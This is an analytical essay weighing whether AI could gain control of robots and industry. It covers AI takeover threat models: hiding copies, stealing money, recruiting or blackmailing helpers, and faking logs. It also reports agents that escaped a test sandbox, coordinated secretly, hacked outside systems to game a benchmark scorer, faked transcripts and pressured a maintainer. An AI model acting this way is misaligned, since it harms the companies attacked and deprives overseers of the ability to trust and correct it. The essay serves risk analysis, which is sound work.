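A conventional welding arm works from a list of positions that an engineer has entered. Its controller calculates the joint angles for each position, and then compares where every joint is with where it should be, many times a second. If $e(t)$ is the gap, a common rule for the correction $u(t)$ is

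$$u(t)=K_p\,e(t)+K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds+K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The three terms respond to the size of the gap, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. The engineer chooses the three constants. The controller's goal, if it can be said to have one, is to close the gap, and nothing in the rule refers to welds, customers or the power supply. If somebody puts the wrong car door in front of the arm, the arm will weld it unless an engineer has fitted a sensor and written an instruction for that case.

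A more elaborate production line can vary its steps. A camera may locate a part that lies at an angle, and scheduling software may select the next order. People set the range of options in advance, so the controller can't make something outside that range or buy more steel.

Some plants can run with almost no staff and very little intelligence because engineers have removed surprises from the work. Each part arrives in a known place, and each station does one job. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, claims that the phone factory it opened in Beijing in 2024 can work around the clock with the lights off and make ten million phones a year. People still design the phone, set up the line and deal with breakdowns, so an empty factory floor is poor evidence that an AI is in charge.

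Factory robots have killed people, but rarely. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years. Most involved a stationary robot that struck someone while moving under its own power, and many happened during maintenance. Perlo and colleagues cite reports that injuries have risen, but *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) looked at industrial robots in general and found that injury rates fell in places that adopted more of them, presumably because the machines took over some of the dangerous work. Both could be true if robots make work safer when they replace a welder but more dangerous when they set the pace for a warehouse picker.

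Anyone near a factory robot arm can press its stop button, and the plant's engineers can rewrite its program. General-purpose AI planners currently have little control over these robots. The International Federation of Robotics expects that to change somewhat, since it says that AI and machine vision are extending what robots can do and that easier programming is attracting new customers. Easier programming also makes it easier for other software to program the robots.

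### Humanoids, promised and delivered

Humanoid robots are meant to do many jobs in places built for people. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them worldwide in 2025, including 5,168 from the Shanghai company AgiBot. Factories installed roughly 46 industrial robots that year for every humanoid shipped.

Companies have announced far more humanoid robots than they have delivered. In March 2025, Elon Musk told Tesla's employees that the company hoped to build about 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids that year. In January 2026, he acknowledged that Optimus was not yet doing significant work in Tesla's factories. The number of humanoids shipped also overstates how much work they do, because many buyers are laboratories that want them for experiments.

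Sceptics can fairly say that no army of robots exists for an AI to take over. But production that starts from almost nothing can multiply quickly, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to the end of the decade, and it is better to judge the robots by what they can do than by how many there are.

### From an instruction to a movement

Many of the newer robots run on a *vision-language-action model*. Perlo and colleagues describe this as treating control as a matter of predicting the next token, the small unit in which a language model reads and writes. RT-2, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a clear early example. Suppose somebody tells a robot arm to put the apple in the bowl:

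1. A camera photographs the table. The software converts the picture and the instruction into a form that the model can process together.
2. The model has already learned from a huge collection of web images and text, so it has some idea of what apples and bowls look like. It predicts the next tokens, much as it would if it were writing a caption.
3. These tokens stand for eight numbers. One tells the robot whether to stop. Three give a change in the hand's position, three give a change in its angle, and one opens or closes the gripper. Each movement takes one of 256 possible values.
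4. A conventional controller turns the requested movement into joint angles and motor currents.
5. The camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats. The largest version of RT-2 managed one to three cycles a second.

Nobody programmed the apple's position or wrote any rules for apples. This makes the robot much more flexible than a welding arm, but it also makes its mistakes harder to predict. It may mistake a tennis ball for the apple and then do the task competently with the wrong object. Perlo and colleagues describe this kind of failure, in which the model misidentifies something in view and builds a plausible but unsafe plan around it.

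In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) report about 6,000 robot trials. RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time with objects, backgrounds and surroundings that the robot had not encountered in training, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor, which had not learned from the web. Knowledge from text and pictures therefore carries over to physical skill, which supports the theorists' case. But RT-2 still failed in nearly four out of ten attempts under these unfamiliar conditions, which makes it too unreliable to run a factory.

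Longer jobs are harder because each step is another chance to fail. If a robot gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and cannot retry, it completes a job of $k$ steps with probability $p^k$. At 95 per cent a step, it completes a 20-step job only 36 per cent of the time. A robot that can notice a mistake and try again will do much better, so recovery matters at least as much as precision.

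In 2025, the BEHAVIOR Challenge tested systems on 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulation. The winning entry, described in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025), scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished tasks. The competitors had demonstrations of every task to train on. A real kitchen would probably have been harder, because models that learn in simulation often struggle with real objects.

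RT-2 falls between the two categories of software. It handles too many tasks to be an ordinary narrow controller, but it doesn't plan beyond the instruction it is given. For longer plans, developers usually add a language model that gives RT-2 its instructions.

### Language models as the boss

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real workplaces, tried this arrangement with a robot vacuum cleaner. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock and colleagues (2025) let language models use simple commands to drive the robot, take pictures and send messages. Software on the robot did the steering. The job was to deliver butter to someone in an office. The researchers divided it into parts such as finding the right package, noticing that the person had moved, and waiting for confirmation that they had taken the butter.

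People who controlled the same robot through the same kind of interface completed 95 per cent of the tasks on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37 per cent and GPT-5 with 30 per cent. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had tuned for robotics, completed only 27 per cent. Clumsy hardware can't explain the gap, because none of the tasks required the robot to have hands. The models had most trouble with spatial reasoning and with people's movements.

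In a test closer to the concerns behind premise 2, the researchers told models that the robot's battery was low and its charger was broken. They offered to repair the charger in return for a picture of somebody's open laptop screen. Opus 4.1 sent a blurry picture, and Andon Labs doubted that it understood the picture was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but disclosed where the laptop was. The test shows that a model in charge of a robot has things to trade, such as what its camera can see, but one exchange like this can't show that a model wants electricity.

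Anthropic's Project Fetch, also from 2025, tested whether a language model could help people control an unfamiliar robot. Two teams of four employees with no robotics experience each had a four-legged robot and a beach ball to retrieve. Only one team could use Claude. Both teams began with the manufacturer's handheld controller, then connected their own computers to their robot, and finally tried to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

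The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. The largest difference came in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the team without Claude got badly stuck. Neither team quite achieved fully autonomous fetching. With only two teams and one afternoon's worth of tasks, the result may depend a good deal on who was on which team.

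At one point the Claude team told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it reached the table.

In Project Fetch, people decided what to run, and Claude supplied code and advice. Butter-Bench gave the model more authority by letting it choose the robot's next action, but only from a short list of commands and on a machine that anyone in the office could pick up. Both tests used models from 2025, so their scores probably understate what models in late 2026 can do. Chatbot safeguards against misuse don't fully carry over to robots, because checking the wording of a request doesn't establish that the resulting movement is safe.

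### Where the authority sits

Most of this evidence supports the sceptics. The driverless fleets stopped because of overload or a system fault, the Cruise car applied a rule it should not have, and factory robots killed people standing within reach. None of the software involved acted to keep itself in operation. People found ways to park the cars, correct the code or withdraw the permits, although the public cannot check the repair in Wuhan.

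The theorists have a stronger case when they argue that a few decisions can move many machines. Feng and colleagues describe a cloud layer that links a whole fleet to shared models and sends out updates over the air. Such a layer let Cruise correct 950 cars without towing them to a workshop, and let Waymo change how its entire fleet treats a dead traffic light. An AI that gained authority over that layer would not have to take over the cars one at a time. The number of robots is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless one also knows who, or what, can send them new instructions.

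Companies may extend that authority for good reasons. In a commentary on the San Francisco blackout, Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing the jam might have required moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the driving software and the remote staff treat every car as independent. The obvious improvement, which a company would install to make the streets safer, is a system that tracks the whole fleet and directs it as one. Such a system could still be a narrow controller that handles only traffic, but it would put thousands of cars under a single planner.

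## Whether an AI without a body could gain control of machines

A single planner could direct a whole city's robotaxis only if a company chose to connect it to them. Premise 3 also claims that an AI could gain control of machines nobody gave it, which many people find much harder to believe. A language model is a very large file that runs on somebody's computers. It can't physically handle tools, and the owners of the world's lorries and welding robots have not given it control of them.

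Sceptics argue that software has no body, so it can't do anything physical by itself. Their second objection, which is much harder to answer, is that intelligence isn't power, so even an AI with some means of acting would run into people who can say no.

### Permits, courts and bulldozers

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, made that point in *How would AI kill all humans?*, a CNA commentary from September 2026. He ranks the paperclip scenario as the second least probable of five ways AI could cause human extinction, and says the story "confuses intelligence with power". He argues that anyone who wanted to cover the planet with paperclip factories would need planning permission. If they got it, the public would protest, interest groups would go to court, and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. Walsh suggests that data centres are the closest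 thing we have to the paperclip scenario, and people are increasingly resisting them.

*Did AGI write this paper?* (Internet Governance Project, 2024) makes the same argument more generally, calling it unrealistic to assume that superior calculation would give an AI unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea* (The Conversation, 2023) accepts that AI could in theory kill large numbers of people, but says this depends largely on humans deciding to give it executive control.

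Walsh's objection about permits doesn't apply to Bostrom's 2003 version, in which the superintelligence builds the factories last. By then it can defeat any attempt to interfere with it, and has probably developed weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, so it wouldn't need planning permission. Data centres are also a weak example, because companies keep building them despite the protests. These companies have money, good lawyers and something that customers want, and an AI that worked through a company could have all of these too.

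But the friction Walsh describes is real, and it matters earlier, while the AI still depends on people who could notice it, refuse to help it or switch it off. Bostrom's story hardly covers this period. Sienicki and Sienicki list what a high test score does not measure: whether a system can act over many steps with little supervision, what resources it can use, which decisions people have authorised it to make, and how its actions combine with those of other people and systems. A brilliant AI could have very little of any of these. They add that formal authority is a poor guide to influence, since a system may have more technical access than anyone intended, and a manager who approves every recommendation unread is in effect letting the system decide.

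### The theorists' answer

Bostrom claims that a superintelligence confined to a text window might talk its way out, and he cites a web page by Yudkowsky about an experiment called the "AI box". Yudkowsky played the AI in a text conversation and tried to talk another person into letting him out. He sometimes succeeded, but he kept the transcripts private, so outsiders can't tell what persuaded people or whether it would work on a trained guard. Whether an AI could talk its way out is also a less pressing question than in 2003, because companies now routinely give AI agents internet access.

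Toby Ord thinks an AI could seize control without robots, and he blames Hollywood and the media for the misconception that it would need them. In the extract from *The Precipice* in Nautilus, he points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won power by using words to get millions of people to fight for them, not by personal strength. He then describes one possible route for an AI. It hides thousands of copies of itself on badly protected computers, takes over millions more machines, steals money from the bank accounts on them, and uses blackmail, propaganda or wages to get people to work for it. At that stage it would be about as powerful as a well-funded criminal underworld, and much harder to get rid of. To control the world, it would still need something more, such as new weapons, a great increase in its own intelligence, or influence over the leaders of major powers.

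The dictators Ord cites show that a person can gain enormous physical power through speech. They are a weaker model for an AI, because they led openly for many years and their followers expected to share in the victory. An AI that has to hide from the authorities can't rally followers in public.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, relies on numbers instead of genius. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes an AI that is no cleverer than a person but can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it. On his illustrative figures, for an AI developed around 2036, training takes $10^{30}$ operations and running one copy takes $10^{14}$ a second, so the computers that trained it could supply

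$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}}=10^{16}\ \text{seconds}\approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

of work. This is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, more than a hundred times the membership of the American armed forces, reserves included. He asks us to imagine a similar number of highly skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most of us would worry about them, although none of them could touch anything on Earth.

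This is a good answer to the "no body" objection. It also fits human history better than the idea of a lone superintelligence does. Ord notes that our mental abilities put us in control of the chimpanzees' future, but no human could have done this alone. It took many people who worked together and built on what earlier generations had learned. However, Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed. The AIs would also run on computers that people own and could unplug. He admits that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he thinks a large population of them would find a way round it.

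In most versions of the reply, the AI gets into computers it isn't supposed to use, obtains money, finds people to act for it, and hides what it is doing until nobody can stop it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

### Getting in

The evidence is by far the best for access. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, in environments meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got round the controls, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that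 the agents also got into other outside systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI asked outside investigators to examine the agents' behaviour, and that two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent a total of six days at the company. According to noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

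The agents were trying to do well on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking through Hugging Face's datasets for the answers, but the investigators later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In the hinge factory example, this would be like leaving the plant and breaking into another company's offices to find out how the sensor counts.

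This is the clearest real example so far of a link between premises 2 and 3. The agents reached the internet and organised themselves because doing so helped with a test score, though nobody had given them either as a final goal. Neither step required a body or ill will. The behaviour was also far from a plan to take over anything, since the agents already had what they needed to run and were trying to raise their score.

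Hugging Face did much of the work of stopping OpenAI's agents. When OpenAI traced the activity and contacted Hugging Face to have the relevant credentials revoked, it learned that the company had already revoked them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), that is how OpenAI discovered that its agents were behind the attack. OpenAI names only computer systems as compromised, not cars, robots or production lines.

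On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some as early as April. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed American government websites, including a Medicare portal, and it paused training of its latest models. These cases, as publicly described, also involved websites and computer networks, with no sign that an agent reached a physical machine.

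Software can damage industrial equipment. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but people built and directed that attack, and CNA notes that someone is thought to have brought the worm in on a USB stick. An AI that had broken into a company's email would still have to find the computers that control the company's machines, learn how that equipment works, and deal with any interlock that isn't on the network. An old press with a mechanical stop may be safer from a hacker than a new robotaxi fleet that accepts software updates over the air.

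The AI may not have to break in, either. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies might willingly put their systems in charge of fleets of robots. It also argues that software currently limits robots more than hardware does, so a sufficiently clever AI could do more with existing robots than their makers can. That is plausible for a warehouse robot that moves clumsily, but better software can't overcome physical limits, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's lack of arms.

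### Paying for things

An AI with money could pay for physical work without controlling a machine. In an example from Walsh's own article, researchers at Stanford used an AI model to design sixteen new viruses and sent the genetic sequences to a mail-order laboratory, which made the viruses and posted them back. Walsh puts the total cost at no more than about $200,000. People placed that order, but a program can also send the file and the payment that started the physical work.

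How an AI would get the money is less clear. Ord suggests theft. Cold Takes mentions research, trading on financial markets and inventions that human partners could sell. It adds that renting a server generally doesn't require anyone to turn up in person, so an AI might pose as an ordinary customer. The July agents were trying to influence a scorer rather than make money, so their success doesn't show whether an AI could raise funds.

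Banks check who their customers are, which makes stolen money hard to spend. Trading profits depend on knowing something that other traders don't, and those traders would have AI too. If a few hundred million copies of one model all offered to write software, the price of software would collapse. These are reasons to doubt the fastest scenarios, but they don't rule out an AI earning enough to rent some servers and pay a few contractors. An AI that already runs a company's purchasing may not need to earn anything, because it can spend the company's budget.

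Karnofsky thinks that trying to avoid the problem by keeping the number of AIs small could be more dangerous in some ways, because the first AI to escape would have little competition for unused computers. He borrows Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who could rent a lot of computing power could run many AIs, which could then earn the money to rent more. This assumes that each AI earns more than it costs to run, and that the people who rent out the computers don't ask what they are for.

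### Finding helpers

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could pay, blackmail or trick people into helping, or just ask them. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who have run their empires from prison. They also mention an AI that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. GPT-4o, a model that often flattered its users, hadn't been trying to win their loyalty, but large numbers of them demanded it back when OpenAI retired it.

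These examples show that a model's words can lead people to act, sometimes in large numbers. But going to a parade takes only an evening, and asking a company to restore a product is legal. An AI trying to take over would need some people to do things that were risky, secret or wrong. It might find a few, but it is unclear whether it could find enough without being caught.

Suppose that each person the AI approaches agrees to help with probability $q$, reports it with probability $r$, and otherwise ignores the message. Suppose also that people decide independently and that one report is enough to end the plan. The chance of recruiting $h$ helpers before anyone reports it is then

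$$P=\left(\frac{q}{q+r}\right)^{h}$$

The formula does not depend on how many people ignore the message, so the only advantage of an AI that can send a billion emails over one that can send a thousand is that it finishes sooner. The percentages below are invented to show how much the result depends on what the AI asks for.

| What the AI asks | Agree | Report it | Chance of one helper | Chance of ten |
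|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join a plot | 1% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Do an ordinary paid job | 50% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 98% |

An AI would therefore do much better with helpers who don't know what their work is for. A contractor who installs servers in a rented building has no reason to report a polite client who pays on time. Karnofsky imagines a similar case, in which human allies rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities have little reason to look inside. These allies know more than the contractor, which makes them more useful to the AI but also more dangerous to it.

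The disguise becomes harder to keep up as the orders get larger or stranger. A few servers are unremarkable, but a private power station would attract journalists, inspectors and perhaps Walsh's activists. The friction he describes has the most effect on orders like this, and a supplier who asks an awkward question may be enough to cause it, even without a court.

Threatening people is riskier than paying them because the target of a threat knows that something is wrong. The supervisor whom Claude 4 blackmailed was fictional, but in one of 122 runs reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent put pressure on a real software maintainer, who refused. We can't tell from one refusal how often people would give in, but the target does have a choice. Even if the target reports the threat, a single report might not end the plan. A maintainer who complains about a pushy message may get no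 reply for weeks, and the authorities may take it for an ordinary scam.

### Staying hidden

MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. It could also prepare many attempts at once, and only one would have to work. This would be a great advantage if all the attempts happened before anyone could react, but otherwise each attempt is also another chance to be caught. If each attempt is as likely to expose the AI as to succeed, success and exposure are equally likely to come first, however many attempts it makes.

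The July incident provides some evidence on both sides. According to Greenblatt, the agents tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were faked. Karnofsky had imagined AIs that use security holes to create "durable 'fakery'", so that a company's servers appear to be doing its work while they do something else. Faked transcripts are a modest version of this, but they are worrying because transcripts are one of the main ways people check what an agent has done.

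On the other hand, the agents didn't hide very well. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and the investigators could read enough of the messages to reconstruct much of what happened. A superintelligence would presumably be more careful, but a sceptic can reasonably ask for more evidence that it could hide successfully if the only evidence is that it is clever enough by definition.

Although the agents were clumsy, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. The behaviour had appeared in its research environment in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and OpenAI concluded that this was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The outside check was also narrow, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's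 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Karnofsky predicted that there would be warning signs, but doubted that people would stop the danger then. He observes that in civil wars and revolutions, people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the July incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one we get. More capable agents could leave fewer traces. But a lack of warnings is dangerous only if an agent is both willing and able to hide something more serious than a bad test score. The July agents are much better evidence of that ability than of any larger purpose.

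### From a foothold to a takeover

An AI that completed all four steps would have servers, some money and a few employees. This satisfies premise 3, because the AI could get things done in the physical world, but it is nowhere near enough for premise 4. Many criminal organisations have as much and have not displaced governments. Ord correctly says that criminals have already done each of the early things on his list using just the internet, but this also shows that these things alone don't lead to world domination.

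Theorists expect an AI's advantage to come mainly from technology. MIRI compares such an AI, at a minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as we do and never stop working. In a week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI expects them to defeat us for the same reason a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century.

Thinking is only part of research, though. Metal has to cool, cells have to grow, and a prototype has to break before anyone knows where it was weak. If a fraction $f$ of the time needed to develop a technology goes on physical tests that can't be hurried, and the rest goes 10,000 times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

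$$\frac{1}{f+\dfrac{1-f}{10{,}000}}$$

An AI that did everything except physical tests 10,000 times faster than people would finish a project about 10 times faster if tests took 10 per cent of the original time, and about 99 times faster if they took 1 per cent. MIRI accepts that tests would be a bottleneck, but replies that clever people find ways to need fewer. The designers of a space probe, for example, can't risk many failures, so they plan carefully and run cheap simulations first. MIRI also expects a superintelligence to favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, because small things can be built and tested faster.

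This reply lowers $f$ by an unknown amount. Simulation may replace nearly all the tests of a well-understood device, but with something really new it may be wrong in the respect that matters, and only a test would reveal the error. Even a tenfold speed-up would be formidable if it lasted, since it would give one side a century of progress in ten years. But ten years is a long time to keep a laboratory secret, and its tests would need equipment, materials and probably people.

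Karnofsky's version depends less on inventions and more on cooperation between AIs. Critics object that many companies and governments would have their own AI to defend themselves. Karnofsky thinks this would not help if the AIs had more in common with one another than with us and were willing to coordinate. The July agents did coordinate, on a scale that would have sounded like fiction a few years earlier. But they were working on the same test and stood to gain from the same trick. An alliance between rival companies' systems would be a big step beyond that, because the systems would have different jobs and different training, and some would be looking for such plots.

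### What robots would change

If the theorists' reply is right, an AI doesn't need direct control of cars and factories to take over, though having it would speed things up. Karnofsky expects AIs to operate large numbers of cars and robots eventually, but says this isn't "strictly necessary" for the situation to be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might need no robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory. Walsh partly agrees with them. He thinks AI is more likely to kill us with an engineered virus than with paperclip factories, but stresses how hard it would be for any virus to kill everyone.

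If a superintelligence could manage without robots, sceptics can't dismiss the danger just by pointing out how few humanoid robots there are. Governments couldn't remove it by keeping AI away from machinery either, if the AI still had an internet connection and a budget. But this also weakens arguments that start from the spread of robots, because another million robots would make less difference to the AI's prospects than one might think.

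The evidence from 2026 suggests that the reply succeeds only in part. Agents can get into computers and work together on a common task. Whether they could make enough money, recruit enough people and stay hidden for long enough is much less certain. The less they could do so, the more physical machines matter, because the AI doesn't have to recruit a person for any job that a machine can do. In the first row of the recruitment table, cutting the number of helpers from ten to three raises the chance of success from 0.1 per cent to 12.5 per cent. That increase could make an attempt worthwhile for an AI that would otherwise have kept cooperating.

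A robot under the AI's control also doesn't question its orders or call the police. Most of the obstacles that Walsh relies on come from people: the planner who refuses a permit, the protester in front of the bulldozer, the driver who won't run her over. Companies that automate remove some of these people from the process for ordinary commercial reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the longer it takes for AI to become very clever, the more robots there will be for it to take over.

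For now, an AI that gained power through rented servers and hired contractors would still depend on people to repair its machines and keep the electricity on. If it harmed those people, its own operation would soon be at risk.

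## Whether machines could keep industry running without people

An AI that wiped out humanity today would soon run out of electricity and replacement chips, because the technicians who supply them would be dead. Suppose a data centre kept its power but got no spare parts, and a tenth of its remaining machines failed every year (an invented rate). After ten years 35 per cent would still work, and after forty years 1.5 per cent. In practice the power would probably fail much sooner. A paperclip maximiser that foresaw this would have reason to keep the technicians alive, because it would make very few paperclips without them.

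This dependence also matters for premise 4, that an AI's means can grow until people cannot stop or replace it. As long as the machines need technicians, the technicians can stop them by refusing to work. Theorists therefore watch for industry that can maintain and reproduce itself. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Lee debate when that might happen. Cotra, one of the investigators of the July 2026 incident, calls AI systems "self-sufficient" if they have the factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep increasing their own numbers without human physical or mental labour. Such systems would keep running even if a plague killed everyone. Cotra thinks an AI would probably need to reach this point before it could cause complete human extinction.

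### What extinction would take

A 2025 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, includes the same requirement. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to kill everyone with any tool it might have. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to.

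The hypothesis held for nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions would raise less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The result would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive. The RAND team also thought that AI could not cause a nuclear launch "at present", because command systems have strict safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. That could change if governments put AI models into the chain of decisions.

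Disease was a more plausible route to extinction. A germ that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The germ would have to kill 99.99995 per cent of the world's eight billion people to leave fewer than 4,000. The team judged that a combination of designed pathogens could probably get close to complete lethality, but an AI would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off when they heard about the outbreak.

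They found that heating the atmosphere was another possible route. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

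From these cases the team derived four things an AI would need:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
4. the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to hunt down survivors after society had collapsed.

Vermeer says an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

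The first item on the list, the objective of causing extinction, is too strict for a paperclip-style scenario. If a paperclip maximiser's factories gave off the gases that RAND describes and it had no reason to filter them, people could die out as a side effect. The other three items still apply, since the factories would have to exist, be beyond people's power to close, and run without human staff.

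Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI could take as long as it liked to deal with isolated survivors, because people who had lost control would probably not get it back. That is a fair criticism of any argument that rests on how hard it is to kill the last few thousand people. But the objection assumes premise 4, and waiting helps an AI only if its machines keep working in the meantime.

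### Repairs, hands and know-how

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and driverless cars for years, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Much of Lee's case is about maintenance. A human body can work for decades in varied conditions, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Nobody will buy a robot if its elbow motor wears out every week. He adds that dancing, which is hard for people, is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it is difficult because it is hard to match the hand's many sensors and precise movements. He is also wary of demonstrations. Six years before the debate, he wrote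 that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. They worked and needed no breakthrough, but they still aren't widespread.

Cotra replies that bad "brains" may hold back existing humanoid robots more than bad bodies do. The butter-delivery test partly supports her, because people who steered the robot through the same interface completed more than twice as many tasks as the best language model did. But the robot had no hands, so the test has no bearing on Lee's worry about grip.

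They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this kind of knowledge because chip production is so profitable, and expects future systems to be good at working out the rest by trial and error. Her answer is more convincing for a chip plant than for the thousands of mundane suppliers it depends on. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised this point, and Cotra said general-purpose robots would probably have to do the suppliers' work.

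Lee's best example may be a mine in Chile where robots do 99 per cent of the work. Someone still has to be there to do the remaining 1 per cent, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole on another continent. Because such jobs are scattered across the world, he thinks a machine civilisation would need far more than a few thousand human helpers, possibly tens of millions.

An AI that depended on human workers would need people alive, but not necessarily free. Cotra and Lee discuss a halfway stage in which an AI makes all the important decisions and workers with cameras and earpieces do what it tells them. Lee believes the technology for this could exist a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. An AI's dependence on people therefore protects them better against extinction than against a permanent loss of control, which also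 counts as an existential catastrophe. Each worker in such a society might be easy to replace, so people would be protected only if large numbers of them refused together.

### Seventeen doublings

If robots could do every job involved in making robots, their numbers would grow like a population of animals. Starting from 10,000, the number after $n$ doublings is

$$N=10{,}000\times 2^{n}$$

The number has to grow 100,000-fold to reach a billion, which takes about 17 doublings. How long that takes depends on the doubling time.

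| Time per doubling | Time for 17 doublings |
|---|---|
| 8 years | 136 years |
| 2 years | 34 years |
| 1 year | 17 years |
| 3 months | a little over 4 years |
| 1 week | about 4 months |

The top row is roughly the pace at which the world's stock of industrial robots grew in 2025.

Most of the growth would come in the last few doublings. After ten doublings there would be about ten million robots, one for every 800 people, and the average person might never have seen one. At one doubling a quarter, seven more would bring the total to 1.3 billion in 21 months, which is less time than many countries need to pass a law.

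Wear slows the process and can stop it. If each robot's work produces $b$ new robots a year and a robot lasts $L$ years on average, the fleet grows at a rate of $b-1/L$. Robots that each produce one new robot a year and last ten years double their number in about nine months. If they last only one year, the new robots only replace those that wear out, and the fleet never grows. Lee makes the same point about the elbow motor.

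The early doublings also don't require robots to reproduce themselves. People in ordinary factories could expand a fleet of 10,000 robots a thousandfold, much as they increased smartphone production. So rapid growth in the number of robots would not by itself show that industry could run without people. Better evidence would be a mine, a smelter and a motor factory that had all run for a year with nobody on site, even for repairs.

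### How fast an economy could copy itself

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, has published several discussions of this kind of growth, which it calls an "industrial explosion". In one of these, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill divide it into three phases. In the first, people do physical work directed by AI. The second brings machines that reproduce themselves, and the third brings manufacturing with atomic precision. They also discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week.

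Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gives the most detailed numbers on how fast physical production could grow if it no longer needed workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes an AI that can do any work a person can do, at a competitive cost, and no other new technology.

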